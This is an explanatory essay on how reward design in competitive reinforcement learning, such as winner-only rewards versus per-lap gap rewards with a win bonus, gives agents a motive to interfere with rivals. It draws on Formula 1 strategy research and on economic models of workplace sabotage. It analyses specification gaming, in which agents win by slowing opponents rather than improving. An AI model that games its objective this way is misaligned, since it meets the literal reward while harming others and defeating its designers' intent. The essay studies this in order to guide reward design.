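# Winner-only rewards in competitive reinforcement learning: why they encourage interference, and what per-step rewards with a win bonus change

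## Rewards, races and the two ways to finish ahead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and repeats. The designer writes the reward but doesn't tell the agent how to act, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go, fight in video games and race drones. In contests like these, an obvious choice is to reward the agent for winning.

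An agent rewarded only for beating a rival gains as much from slowing the rival down as from going faster itself. Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, gave this as one reason to drop a pure winner reward, and instead rewarded their agents for the gap to the other car on every lap, plus a bonus for winning. Other designers have made similar changes. Whether such a change removes the motive to interfere depends on how often the agent is rewarded, whether it is rewarded for a rival's loss, and how large the win bonus is. Discussions of reward design often fail to separate these three factors, but a race between two cars is enough to show how they differ.

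### The race as a learning problem

Suppose two cars race over fifty laps and a learning agent controls one of them. Each race is one episode. On each lap, the agent observes things like tyre wear and the distance to the other car, then chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function from states to probabilities over actions, so the agent can randomize its choices and defend a corner on, say, seven laps out of ten.

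The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, which is r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₀ for a fifty-lap race. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many systems also multiply each reward by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

A reward is sparse if it arrives rarely and dense if it arrives at most steps. A winner-only reward is about as sparse as a reward can be. In a fifty-lap race, the agent receives nothing for forty-nine laps, then one number that depends only on who crossed the line first. A step term instead gives a reward on every lap. It can be an own-time term, which depends only on the agent's own speed or lap time, or a gap term, which depends on the agent's lead or deficit against the rival. If the rival spins off, the gap term jumps but the own-time term doesn't change.

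Subtracting the opponents' reward turns one kind into the other. OpenAI (2018) trained agents for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, on a reward made mostly of statistics that human players watch, such as net worth, kills and deaths. It then subtracted the other team's average reward from each agent's own. Net worth measures how well an agent is doing for itself, but after the subtraction, gold that the opponents failed to earn also counted in the agent's favour.

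If the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, the rewards always add up to zero and the game is zero-sum. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the rewards always add up to one and the game is constant-sum. The two games are strategically equivalent because in both, one side can gain only what the other loses. Rewarding both cars by the gap between them also makes the game zero-sum, because one car's lead is the other's deficit. Rewarding each car for its own time makes the game general-sum, because both cars can do well or badly in the same race.

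The rival usually comes from self-play, which means training an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself. OpenAI's Dota agents started from random behaviour and played 80% of their games against their current selves and 20% against past ones. The opponent improves as the agent does and learns the same tricks.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses that phrase for behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective but misses the intended outcome, like a student who gets good homework marks by copying. Blocking, or winning a race by holding up a rival, is specification gaming if the racing team wanted a fast driver and used winning as a convenient stand-in, but not if the team wanted trophies.

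### Push or block

A car finishes ahead by lowering its own time or by raising its rival's. Suppose that the two cars are equal, so that each wins half the time if neither does anything special. Luck with traffic and tyres spreads the difference between their finishing times around zero, in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The agent can do one of two things in a race:

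- Push, which cuts its own time by 1 second and leaves the rival alone.
- Block, which costs it 0.5 seconds and costs the rival 2 seconds.

Pushing puts the agent 1 second ahead on average, and blocking puts it 1.5 seconds ahead. The agent wins if bad luck does not erase the lead, which has a probability of Φ(1/5) = 57.9% for pushing and Φ(1.5/5) = 61.8% for blocking, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The scores for both actions under four rewards are below, with one second worth one point.

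| Reward | Push | Block | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-only: 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 0.579 | 0.618 | Block |
| Own time: 1 point per second saved | 1 | −0.5 | Push |
| Final gap: 1 point per second ahead | 1 | 1.5 | Block |
| Own time plus a win bonus W | 1 + 0.579W | −0.5 + 0.618W | Block if W is above about 39 |

Under the winner-only reward, blocking brings about four extra wins per hundred races. Only the difference between the two finishing times decides the winner, so slowing the rival by a second helps as much as finishing a second sooner. This gives the racer a reason to consider interference, but whether it is the better choice depends on the track, the rules and the rival's skill. In this example, the block has to slow the rival by more than 1.5 seconds. If it slowed the rival by only 1 second, its net gain would be half a second, and pushing would be better under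 this reward as well.

Self-play makes things worse. If both cars learn and the effects of their actions simply add up, both end up blocking, because blocking moves the gap half a second further in a car's favour than pushing does, whatever the other car does. Each then wins half its races, as it would if both pushed. But when both push, each finishes 1 second faster than it otherwise would, and when both block, each finishes 2.5 seconds slower. The rewards don't reflect this 3.5-second loss per car, because they total one win per race either way, and a designer who watches only win rates during training will miss it too.

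The reward in the final-gap row could instead be given after each lap, as the change in the gap over that lap, and the fifty rewards would add up to the final gap. The reward would then be dense, but blocking would still beat pushing by 1.5 to 1. A reward for own time given once at the finish is as sparse as a winner-only reward, yet it gives the agent no reason to lose half a second hurting the rival. So more frequent rewards do not by themselves remove the motive to interfere, which depends on whether the rival's loss affects the reward. Adding a win bonus to a gap term does not help either, because both parts of that reward favour the block.

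In Ding's experiments with *Street Fighter*, the sparse reward is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The dense reward that replaces it is a weighted difference between the damage an agent inflicts and the damage it takes, with a bonus for winning and a penalty for losing. This rewards the agent for each blow that harms its opponent, which is appropriate in a fighting game. The user can make the agent more or less aggressive by changing the weights.

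### How big is a big bonus?

The last row of the table is the one closest to common practice, and the answer there depends on a number. Choosing the block over the push gives up 1.5 points of own time and buys 0.0387 of a win. The block is therefore better when 0.0387 × W is more than 1.5, which happens once W passes 38.8. In general:

threshold bonus = own-time points given up ÷ extra probability of winning

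The threshold of 39 looks large beside the single point that pushing earns, but it is small compared with the step term's total over a race. An own-time term that subtracts one point per second adds up to −5,400 over an hour and a half. A designer who wanted the bonus and the step term to be of similar size might well choose a bonus of 5,400, nearly 140 times the threshold. Only the 1.5 points by which the actions differ matter when sizing the bonus, because the rest of the total is the same whichever action the agent picks. Fieni and colleagues did set their bonus at roughly the size of the summed step reward, but their step term was a gap term, which has no such threshold.

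The threshold also depends on how many points a second is worth. If a second is worth two points, the threshold doubles to about 78, and a bonus of 50 is no longer large enough to make blocking worthwhile. Calling a bonus "small" therefore doesn't describe the agent's incentives unless the per-step reward is also stated.

The threshold also depends on luck, because interference is most tempting when it can plausibly change the result. With a standard deviation of 20 seconds instead of 5, pushing wins 52.0% of races and blocking wins 53.0%, and the bonus has to exceed about 151 before blocking is the better choice. With a standard deviation of 1 second, the figures are 84.1% and 93.3%, and the threshold drops to about 16. Without luck, pushing wins every race by a second, so no bonus could justify blocking.

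Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, studied that situation in a two-car game with no randomness. Each car's payoff is its own progress plus a weight w for being ahead at the end of a short planning horizon. When the leader can block a pass that would otherwise happen, blocking raises its chance of staying ahead from zero to one, so the division in the formula drops out. They proved that a leader who commits to a line first will block whenever w is at least as large as the progress it gives up by blocking.

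### Why a winner-only reward is hard to learn from

So far we have assumed that the agent already has accurate estimates of what each action is worth. In practice it has to learn these values by racing, and here a winner-only reward has a weakness unrelated to interference.

Winner-only rewards are weak partly because each race gives the learner so little information. A result that can only be a win or a loss carries at most one bit, and according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), it carries a full bit only when the learner succeeds half the time. Near 0% or 100%, it carries very little. A beginner who loses to a champion in 99 races out of 100 gets about 0.08 bits per race. Self-play helps because an agent and its copy are evenly matched. Without an even match, an agent may wait a long time for any reward. As *Reinforcement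 Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) explains, rarer rewards take longer to discover and then need more repetition before the learner can tell which actions produced them.

Even when races are evenly matched, an agent learns slowly from wins and losses alone. Blocking wins 61.8% of races and pushing wins 57.9%, but the agent needs about 1,300 races of each kind before that difference is twice its standard error. If the reward is the final gap in seconds, it needs about 800, a modest improvement for a reward that records the whole margin of victory. Rewarding each lap reduces the number much further. Assume that the push or block happens on one lap and has its whole effect there, and that luck is spread evenly and independently over all fifty laps. The agent can then distinguish the two tactics equally well from the change in the gap on that lap after about 16 races of each kind,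 because luck on the other forty-nine laps no longer affects the comparison.

This advantage of dense rewards is also a drawback here, because after those 16 races the agent has learned that blocking increases its reward. A dense reward with a gap term can therefore lead an agent to interfere sooner than a winner-only reward would.

The lap-by-lap figure also relates to the other half of the difficulty, the credit assignment problem, which is how to divide credit for a result among the many decisions that led to it. The phrase goes back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky in 1961. When the only reward comes at the end, the learning algorithm has to assign credit across the entire episode. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) gives such a task a "credit assignment length" equal to its full number of steps. A game of Dota 2 has about 20,000 steps, by OpenAI's count. Discounting delayed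 rewards adds to the problem. OpenAI's longest setting halved a reward's value for every five minutes of delay, so at the start of a typical 45-minute game, a win was worth about 1/512 of its full value.

A common way to learn from a final result is to apply one score for the episode to every action in it. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) points out that most of those actions did not affect the outcome, so the update can reward coincidences. If an agent wins a race despite one clumsy lap, the update reinforces that lap too. Only repeated episodes can show which actions mattered because, as *SpikeCredit* (2026) notes, many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final result.

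Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, built a very small problem to show how badly credit can be misassigned. The agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch, its last action determines whether it gets 1 or 0. On the other, a coin toss determines the reward, whatever the agent does. An agent that wins the coin toss deserves no credit for its last action, just as a driver deserves none for the lap on which a rival's engine failed. None of the prominent existing methods that Li and colleagues tried assigned credit fully correctly.

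Their remedy replaces the final reward with a reward at each step, in proportion to how much that step's action caused the result. They also prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward the change in a score assigned to each state, has the same property under certain conditions. This guarantee is useful to a designer worried about slow learning, but not to one worried about interference. If blocking was the best policy under the winner-only reward, it is still the best policy after the redistribution, and the agent will probably find it faster.

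Sparsity is also not quite the same as difficulty. Dense rewards are generally easier to learn from, all else being equal, but *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that sparsity is not what makes credit assignment hard, and that filling in the gaps need not make it easier. For example, if the car earns one point for every lap it completes, however it drives, the reward becomes dense but the agent learns nothing new about driving.

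OpenAI tested how much win-or-lose rewards slow learning in the one-against-one version of Dota 2. Its usual agent earned rewards for kills and other intermediate achievements. An agent rewarded only for winning or losing trained about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while partway through. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating scale for players, against 90 for OpenAI's best agent. A score of 70 was still semi-professional level, and OpenAI listed the result among its surprises because the win-or-lose reward had worked so well. In *Street Fighter*, Ding found that the standard algorithms could not learn to play well from the +1 and −1 alone. In simulated drone races, however, the agents in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) had their highest average win rate with sparse competitive rewards.

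Some of this variation may depend on what the agent knows before training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay about large language models, argues that a success-or-failure reward provides few bits of information, but that those bits are directly relevant to the task. A model that already has most of the skills it needs can improve quickly with so few bits. An agent that starts from scratch has to learn everything from them, including how to stay on the track.

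## Formula 1 race strategy: the gap on every lap plus a bonus for winning

Fieni and colleagues start each Formula 1 agent with a policy that can already run a race alone, so training adds only what the agent needs to race against one other car. They cite interference as a reason for rejecting a winner-only reward, so their simulation is a good place to check whether the reward they chose removes the motive to interfere.

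### Racing from the pit wall

The agent does the job of the pit wall, the engineers beside the track who decide a car's strategy. Once per lap, it decides how much fuel energy the car may use, how much battery energy to use or recover, and whether to call the car in for soft, medium or hard tyres. Soft tyres are the fastest when new but wear out the soonest, and the rules require each car to use at least two of the three types. Burning fuel early makes the car lighter and therefore faster for the rest of the race. The simulation turns these choices into a lap time. It has no weather, crashes or safety cars, so the same choices always lead to the same race.

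*Benchmarking Learning-Based Formula 1 Race Strategies* (Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2025) puts a normal lap of the Bahrain circuit at 93.1 seconds, a lap that ends in the pit lane at 104.6 and the lap after it at 108.2. Each stop therefore adds 26.6 seconds, which the car has to make up on fresh tyres.

The two cars affect each other's lap times only through the air. A car that follows closely drives in the leader's wake, where it has less drag on the straights but also less downforce, the air pressure that holds it to the track in corners. The follower can gain time from this on a fast circuit such as Monza, but it loses time at Bahrain, which has many corners. To find out how much, the team used the model from *Game Theory in Formula 1* (Fieni, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), which treats a single lap as a game in which each car minimizes its own lap time. If the gap at the start of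 the lap is between 0.2 and 1.35 seconds, the time lost depends roughly linearly on the gap. Outside that range, the follower loses no time.

An agent knows everything about its own car but only what a real team could see of its rival: tyre age, whether the car is stopping, whether it has already used two types of tyre, and the gap. The agent can't see the rival's battery level.

The policy has two parts. The first is the single-car policy from the 2025 benchmarking paper, which learned to finish as fast as possible with no rival on the track. It came within about 5 seconds of the best possible time for a race of an hour and a half. Fieni and colleagues froze this part and used races between two cars to train only the second part, which they call the interaction module. The module also receives information about the rival and outputs a correction, which the agent adds to the frozen policy's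 choice to get its action.

Training uses self-play, starting with the single-car policy as the opponent. After that, the system saves a copy of the learner whenever its Elo rating climbs 10 points above that of the best agent so far, and picks each race's opponent at random from the highest-rated copies. Beating a strong opponent raises an Elo rating more than beating a weak one. Elo ratings depend only on who won, so the system chooses opponents by a winner-only measure even though the learner's reward also includes the gap on every lap. Fieni and colleagues ran 12,000 races in about three hours on a single workstation, and the agents improved little after the 2,000th.

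### The case against a winner reward

Fieni and colleagues write that the aim is to finish ahead of the opponent. They considered rewarding exactly that, but decided against it on the grounds that a pure winner reward destabilises training, is sparse, and leads agents to focus "primarily on interfering with one another". Sparse rewards are a problem in reinforcement learning generally, but the claims about instability and interference needed an experiment. Fieni and colleagues trained no agent on a winner-only reward for comparison, and they don't describe what the interference looked like. They may have seen it in early trials, but the paper gives no evidence of it.

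Fieni and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes, on the interaction module. In one set-up, two copies of the single-car policy raced each other. In the other, a trained agent replaced the copy that started behind. All four trained agents finished sooner than the single-car policy had from the same position. The module therefore helps a car that is following another, but the comparison cannot show how a different reward would have affected the results, because every trained agent had learned from the same one.

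A direct test would train the module twice, once on each reward, and compare how much time the rivals lose. Each run takes only three hours.

A study of another racing series provides some evidence on stability. In *Formula-E multi-car race strategy development*, Liu, Fotouhi and Auger trained agents for Formula E, a series for electric cars, in twelve-lap races with several competitors. Apart from penalties for things like impossible actions and flat batteries, the agents received a reward only at the finish, based mainly on finishing order. Training worked, producing 29 successively saved policies over about four days of computing, with race times that fell and then levelled off. But Liu and colleagues also gave a car partial credit for finishing close behind the one ahead, because sudden jumps in reward are hard for neural networks to fit. They used an algorithm that limits the size of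 each update, and kept old policies as opponents. Agents can evidently train stably on a reward for finishing order with these measures, so "destabilises" seems to describe one set-up rather than a general rule.

These races provide no evidence about whether the reward encourages interference, because the agents had no option to block another car. An agent could only choose to chase a car, overtake it, hold the gap to it or ignore it.

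### What a second is worth on each lap

Fieni and colleagues settled on a reward with two parts. On every lap, the agent receives minus the gap, which is the number of seconds by which it trails its rival. A car 3 seconds behind gets −3 and a car 3 seconds ahead gets +3, ignoring a scaling factor that makes no difference here. At the end, the car in front also receives a fixed bonus, c_win. Rewards are not discounted.

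On each lap, the agent's reward includes the whole gap rather than just the change since the previous lap, which would add up to the final margin. A second gained earlier therefore counts on more laps. In a three-lap race, a second gained on lap 1 improves the gap after all three laps and is worth 3 points, while a second gained on lap 3 is worth 1.

For a race of n laps, let g₀ be the gap at the start and let dⱼ be the agent's time on lap j minus the rival's. The gap after lap k is

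gₖ = g₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ

The step rewards add up to minus the sum of all the gaps from g₀ to gₙ. The first lap's difference d₁ appears in n of those gaps, d₂ appears in n − 1, and dₙ appears only in the last, so

sum of step rewards = −[(n + 1)g₀ + n·d₁ + (n − 1)·d₂ + … + 1·dₙ]

The Bahrain Grand Prix has 57 laps, so a second gained on the first lap is worth 57 points, a second gained on lap 29 is worth 29, and a second gained on the last lap is worth 1. In a real race, all three are worth the same.

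Because the reward counts the gap on every lap, it favours late stops and early speed. A stop loses the car 26.6 seconds whenever it happens, but stopping three laps earlier keeps those seconds in the gap for three more laps, which lowers the agent's reward by about 80 points before any benefit from the tyres. By contrast, the 2025 single-car policy learned from a reward that counts every second once.

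The bonus roughly equals the sum of the step rewards. If the gap averages 5 seconds, the 58 readings from start to finish add up to 290 points, and the bonus would be near that. Its value in seconds depends on when the agent gains them, because a gain that lasts is counted again on every remaining lap. The bonus is worth as much as a gain of about 5 seconds on the first lap, about 10 at half distance, and 290 on the last lap. Late in a close race, the step rewards hardly matter, and the agent faces something close to a winner-only reward.

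### The rewards still add up to a constant

If both cars receive this reward, their step rewards cancel on every lap, as with any gap term. Barring a dead heat, one car finishes ahead and gets the bonus, so the two cars' rewards over the race add up to c_win however they drive.

Fieni and colleagues call this a non-zero-sum game, which is literally true because the two cars' rewards add up to c_win. But the game is constant-sum, so it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one. Subtracting half the bonus from each car's reward would bring the total to zero without changing either car's best action. Aguad and Thraves's *Optimizing pit stop strategies in Formula 1 with dynamic programming* (2024) models a very similar contest as zero-sum, in which two drivers choose when to stop and which tyres to fit, and the leader decides first on each lap.

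The new reward is still zero-sum, so if the winner reward did destabilise training, leaving the zero-sum setting cannot be the fix. Any improvement most likely comes from the agent getting a signal on every lap.

The agent also still has a motive to interfere, as it did with the gap term in the push-or-block example. If the rival loses a second on lap 1 of 57, the agent gains 57 points, the same as if the agent had saved a second itself.

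The gap reward can also give a car a reason to slow its rival when a winner-only reward would not. If only the result counts, a car that is 20 seconds ahead with five laps left has nothing to gain from slowing its rival. With the gap reward, it gains up to five points for every second the rival loses, one for each remaining lap.

### How the trained agents raced

None of this means that the agents interfered. The race that Fieni and colleagues describe in most detail looks like ordinary, if rather clever, Formula 1 strategy.

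Agent A starts half a second behind agent B, both on medium tyres. A drops back to about 1.6 seconds behind, just outside B's wake, and saves fuel there. On lap 19 A stops for soft tyres. B stays out until lap 22 and rejoins behind A. This is an undercut, in which a car stops before the car ahead of it and uses the pace of its fresh tyres to gain enough time to lead once both have stopped. A stops again on lap 33, just before B would have passed it, and spends the next 17 laps catching B, whose tyres are wearing out. A wins by 12.82 seconds after about an hour and a half.

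In an undercut, the agent (A) takes a place from its rival (B) mainly through its own speed. The move barely slows B, except for any time B then spends in A's wake. Because of the lap weights, A also loses those 80 points up front by stopping on lap 19 instead of lap 22.

Fieni and colleagues credit the interaction module with the undercut, and A's retreat to 1.6 seconds looks like a response to B. The timing of A's stop is weaker evidence of the module's role. In the 2025 benchmarking paper by Fieni and colleagues, the first stop came on lap 18 both for the agent racing alone and in the mathematically optimal strategy. A stopped one lap later than that and B four laps later, so A may have gained the place partly because B waited too long.

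B made its last stop on lap 49, replacing soft tyres that were 27 laps old with a new set, although A would now finish ahead whatever B did. A winner-only reward gives an agent no reason to do this. Once the race is lost, every remaining action earns the same reward, so training cannot reinforce good driving over bad. With the gap reward, B can still improve its score by losing by less.

However, the stop may be due as much to the frozen policy. With about eight laps left, the new tyres had to be about 3.3 seconds a lap faster than the old ones to recover the 26.6 seconds lost in the stop. To improve the sum of the gaps, they had to be about 6.2 seconds a lap faster, because the time lost comes first and so counts on more laps than the time saved. A late stop is therefore easier to justify for an agent that minimizes race time, as the frozen policy learned to do, than for one that follows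 the gap reward. Fieni and colleagues also describe B as putting a competitive race time first.

Agent A was far better than the rest, with an Elo rating that settled at 1970, against 970 for D, 946 for B and 914 for C. By the standard Elo formula, a lead of 1,000 points means winning about 99.7% of the time, and A did beat all three. But Méndez and Thraves (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy* that the agents raced only each other, in pairs, at one circuit and without random events.

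The best evidence against interference is that the race times of A, B and C barely changed from one opponent to the next. If A had been winning by slowing its rivals down, B and C should have been clearly slower against A than against each other. The times stayed similar even though all three adapted their strategies to the opponent. A always made two stops but adjusted their timing, while B and C also changed the number of stops. B made two against A and one against C, and C made three when it started ahead of A and two when it started behind B.

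The agents seem to have interfered little, even though they had a full motive to do so. Without a group trained on winner-only rewards for comparison, we can't attribute the low interference to the reward.

### Few ways to get in the way

One likely explanation is that the simulation gives the agent hardly any way to interfere with other cars. Its choices directly affect only its own car. It cannot swerve, brake early or defend a corner, and the simulation has no rule that makes overtaking difficult. The gap between two cars changes by the difference in their lap times, so a faster car gets ahead once it has made up its deficit, and a slower car in front can't hold it up.

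The only remaining way to interfere is through the wake, which slows a rival that is between 0.2 and 1.35 seconds behind the leader. The rival can get out of this range by dropping back a little, as A did.

An agent that trains for thousands of races against the same few opponents might also learn to time its stops to provoke one of them into a bad decision. Its rival can see when it stops and how old its tyres are, and B and C changed their plans depending on whom they were racing. The steady race times suggest that, if this happened, it did little damage.

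The frozen policy is a second restraint on interference. It was trained only on its own race time, so every agent and its first opponent start out trying to drive a fast race. This affects where learning starts, but it doesn't change the reward. Training would still push the module towards a correction that hurt the rival if that correction raised the agent's reward. But the module would have to find it first, and most small changes to a good racing strategy make the car slower.

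Both restraints, the lack of any way to block and the fast underlying policy, would have applied equally to agents trained on a winner-only reward, so those agents might have raced just as cleanly.

### Electric cars and the value of denying a slipstream

*Competitor-aware Race Management for Electric Endurance Racing* (De Vries, van den Eshof and colleagues, 2026) describes a related simulation of 45-lap races between two electric cars at the Zandvoort circuit. Fieni and colleagues say that this work adapted their set-up, although they consider the two problems substantially different. Energy is scarce in an electric race, and a car in another's slipstream uses less of it, so it can spend less time charging at its pit stop. The leader therefore has a reason to deny its rival the advantage of following.

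The agents receive their main reward at the finish. An agent gains a fixed amount for winning or loses the same amount for losing, and a further part of the reward is proportional to the final gap. De Vries and colleagues added rewards during the race through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Each second counts once, whichever lap it comes from, but an agent still gains as much when its rival loses a second as when it saves one itself.

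In the race that de Vries and colleagues describe, the leading car used a lot of energy in the opening laps. At higher speed, the car behind saves less by following. The policy had also trained against a pool of its own earlier versions, many of which responded to a fast start by dropping back to conserve energy and so lost the slipstream. The leader then pitted as early as it reasonably could, so that its rival would have nobody to follow. De Vries and colleagues say that the defending car gives up battery energy and accepts a longer charge to reduce its opponent's advantage.

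This is interference in the sense used here, an action that lowers the rival's performance, and it also lowers the agent's own. It includes provoking the rival into a bad decision, which is hard to find at Bahrain. The tactic is fair racing, but it failed. The follower left the pits 6 seconds ahead and eventually led by 19.4 seconds. The car that started second won all 1,000 test races.

De Vries and colleagues found no aggressive defending in the same simulation, where they computed each lap separately for a driver who weighs position at the end of the lap heavily and lap time lightly. Blocking a pass that is going to happen anyway only loses time, so the drivers never blocked. The leader in Liniger and Lygeros's two-car game had the same motive to block, and did so because the block would succeed.

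### What other designers pay for a place

A designer can reward an agent for its own speed by including its lap time in the reward, but then has to decide how many seconds a place is worth. Four Formula 1 strategy systems each set this value differently.

| System | Reward | Value of one place |
|---|---|---|
| Fieni and colleagues, two cars | Minus the gap on each lap, plus a bonus for winning | From about 5 seconds on the first lap to 290 on the last, if the gap averages 5 seconds |
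| Fieni and colleagues, one car | A constant minus own lap time | Nothing |
| Méndez and Thraves | Minus own lap time, plus 300 × championship points, plus 150 × (21 − position) | From 150 seconds outside the top ten to 2,250 seconds for first over second |
| Thomas and colleagues | 1 per lap, plus 100 × championship points | No value in seconds, because lap time earns nothing |

Of the four rewards, only the single-car reward gives an agent no motive to interfere. Its designers chose it because a simulation without competitors has no finishing positions to reward. An agent trained on it also has no reason to defend or attack a position, which is why the later paper needed the interaction module.

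Méndez and Thraves simulated a full grid of twenty cars, with safety cars, retirements and uncertain overtaking. Their agent chooses only when to stop and which tyres to fit. On each lap it loses one reward point per second, so the value of a place can be expressed in seconds. Formula 1 awards 25 championship points for first place, 18 for second, 15 for third, and so on down to 1 for tenth. Moving from second to first brings 7 championship points, worth 2,100 seconds, plus 150 for the position, a total of 2,250 seconds, or more than 37 minutes. Moving from third to second is worth 1,050 seconds, and from eleventh to tenth 450. Below tenth, where no one scores championship points, each place gained is worth 150 seconds. At 26.6 seconds a stop, the agent could make five extra stops to move from fifteenth to fourteenth and still increase its total reward.

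With these reward weights, the own-time term does almost nothing to discourage interference. A tactic that slows the agent by one second in each race breaks even if it turns second place into first once in 2,250 races. The term is still useful because it gives the learner feedback on every lap and distinguishes between strategies that lead to the same position.

In this system, too, interference is limited by what the agent can do to its rivals. In one respect it can do more than in the two-car simulation, because a car that catches another often fails to pass, so an agent on worn tyres can hold up the cars behind it. But the rivals don't learn. They decide when to stop and which tyres to use with statistical models fitted to past races. These models account for factors such as tyre age, safety cars and the rival's own position, but not the agent's tactics, so an agent would find it hard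 to bait the rivals.

Méndez and Thraves compared their agents with an optimiser that minimises the car's own remaining race time and ignores the competition. Their best agent finished 0.33 places ahead of it on average in fully simulated races, and 0.49 places ahead when rivals' decisions and safety cars came from the real 2024 races. These gaps are only a rough measure of what an agent gains by training among rivals with places at stake, because the agent, unlike the optimiser, could also allow for future safety cars. Finishing positions also don't show whether the agent gained places by going faster or by holding others up.

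The fourth system is a race strategy agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy* (Thomas, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained in a simulator belonging to the Mercedes team. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each normal lap, however fast. After the stop that the rules require, each further stop brings a penalty of 10 in place of that reward, and breaking the tyre rules brings a penalty of 1,000. At the finish, the agent receives 100 times its championship points, so a win is worth 2,500, while all the laps of a Bahrain race together are worth less than 60. Speed therefore matters only as a way to gain places. Finishing first instead of second is worth as much as avoiding about 64 extra pit stops.

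This is close to a reward for the result alone, spread over the ten positions that score points. Thomas and colleagues decided against rewarding progress during the race because, they argue, no one can tell mid-race whether a decision was good. In the race between A and B, for example, A was behind after its second stop, and the gap reward penalized it lap after lap, although the stop was part of a winning strategy.

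The agent learned despite the sparse reward. Over 1,920 simulated races at Bahrain, in a car with an expected average finish of 5.5, it averaged 5.33. Mercedes's own strategy model averaged 5.86, and a choice among published strategies averaged 5.63. Only one car was learning, so this doesn't test Fieni and colleagues' claim about instability among agents that train against each other. It does show that a race-strategy agent can learn without a reward for the gap. King's College London's *AI-driven race strategy could give Formula One teams competitive advantage* (2026), a later report on the same project, also supports this, stating that the models learned to undercut their rivals without being directly trained to.

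## Prizes and sabotage among workers and footballers

The Formula 1 agents had few ways to interfere, and none of their designers trained the same agent on two different rewards to compare the results. Economists have made this kind of comparison with people. They study tournaments, contests where pay depends on who does best rather than on how much each person does. A worker can win a tournament by making a colleague do worse, which economists call sabotage. Sabotage includes breaking a colleague's tools, withholding information and passing on false information.

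### Lazear's model

Lazear (1989) argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, narrowing the pay gap reduces uncooperative behaviour. Managers often argue instead that equal pay prevents conflict among workers, but Lazear found this far from obvious, since equal pay can also annoy the best workers.

In the model, two workers compete. Whoever produces more gets a prize M and the other gets a smaller prize m, so the prize gap is Δ = M − m. Each worker chooses an amount of effort e, which raises the worker's own output, and an amount of sabotage s, which lowers the other's. In the simplest version, worker 1's output is

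y₁ = e₁ − s₂ + luck₁

and worker 1 wins if y₁ is greater than y₂, which means that

(e₁ + s₁) − (e₂ + s₂) > luck₂ − luck₁

Worker 1's effort and sabotage enter this condition in the same way, so a unit of either helps equally, as a second did in the push-or-block example. Let p be the extra chance of winning that one more unit brings. That unit is then worth p × Δ to the worker. But effort is tiring and sabotage takes trouble to hide, and each further unit costs more than the last. A worker therefore adds effort and sabotage until

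cost of the next unit of effort = cost of the next unit of sabotage = p × Δ

If the prize gap widens, the right-hand side grows, and the worker does more of both. Raising both prizes by the same amount changes neither, because only the gap appears in the condition.

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) tested the model in a laboratory, and its parameters illustrate why a narrower gap can be better. Effort costs e²/70, sabotage costs s²/20, and luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −60 and +60, so p is 1/120. Each worker then chooses e = 7Δ/24 and s = Δ/12. With two workers and a gap of 120, effort is 35, sabotage is 10 and average output is 25 per worker. If a unit of output is worth one unit of money, subtracting each worker's costs of 22.5 leaves 2.5. With a gap of 67, output falls to about 14 and costs to 7, leaving about 7. Without sabotage, the best gap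 would be 120.

Narrowing the gap can even raise output if workers are already close to their limit. Suppose nobody can put in more than 20 units of effort. With a gap of 120, workers put in all 20 but also commit 10 units of sabotage, so output is 10. A gap of 69 is still enough to get all 20, and sabotage falls to about 6, so output rises to about 14.

The size of the prize gap matters to people because they weigh it against fatigue and risk. In a racing agent's reward, the win bonus corresponds to the prize gap, and the own-time points that the agent gives up correspond to the fatigue and risk. An agent trained on a winner-only reward has no such points to give up, so multiplying its reward by ten leaves its best policy unchanged.

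### Wider prize gaps in the laboratory

Saboteurs hide what they do, so reliable records from real workplaces hardly exist. Harbring and Irlenbusch recruited 336 students to play 30 rounds of a game in groups of one employer and three workers. In each round, the employer chose the total pay and a prize gap of 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 points, where 200 points were worth one euro. The workers saw this choice, then each picked a level of effort and a level of sabotage. Sabotage reduced the output of both colleagues. In the basic version, the instructions used the neutral labels A and B for effort and sabotage.

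The table gives Harbring and Irlenbusch's estimates of how much each worker's behaviour changed compared with flat pay, where all three workers earned the same.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | +7.1 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| 96 | +13.4 | +5.3 | +2.8 |
| 144 | +17.6 | +6.4 | +4.9 |
| 192 | +20.9 | +8.2 | +4.7 |

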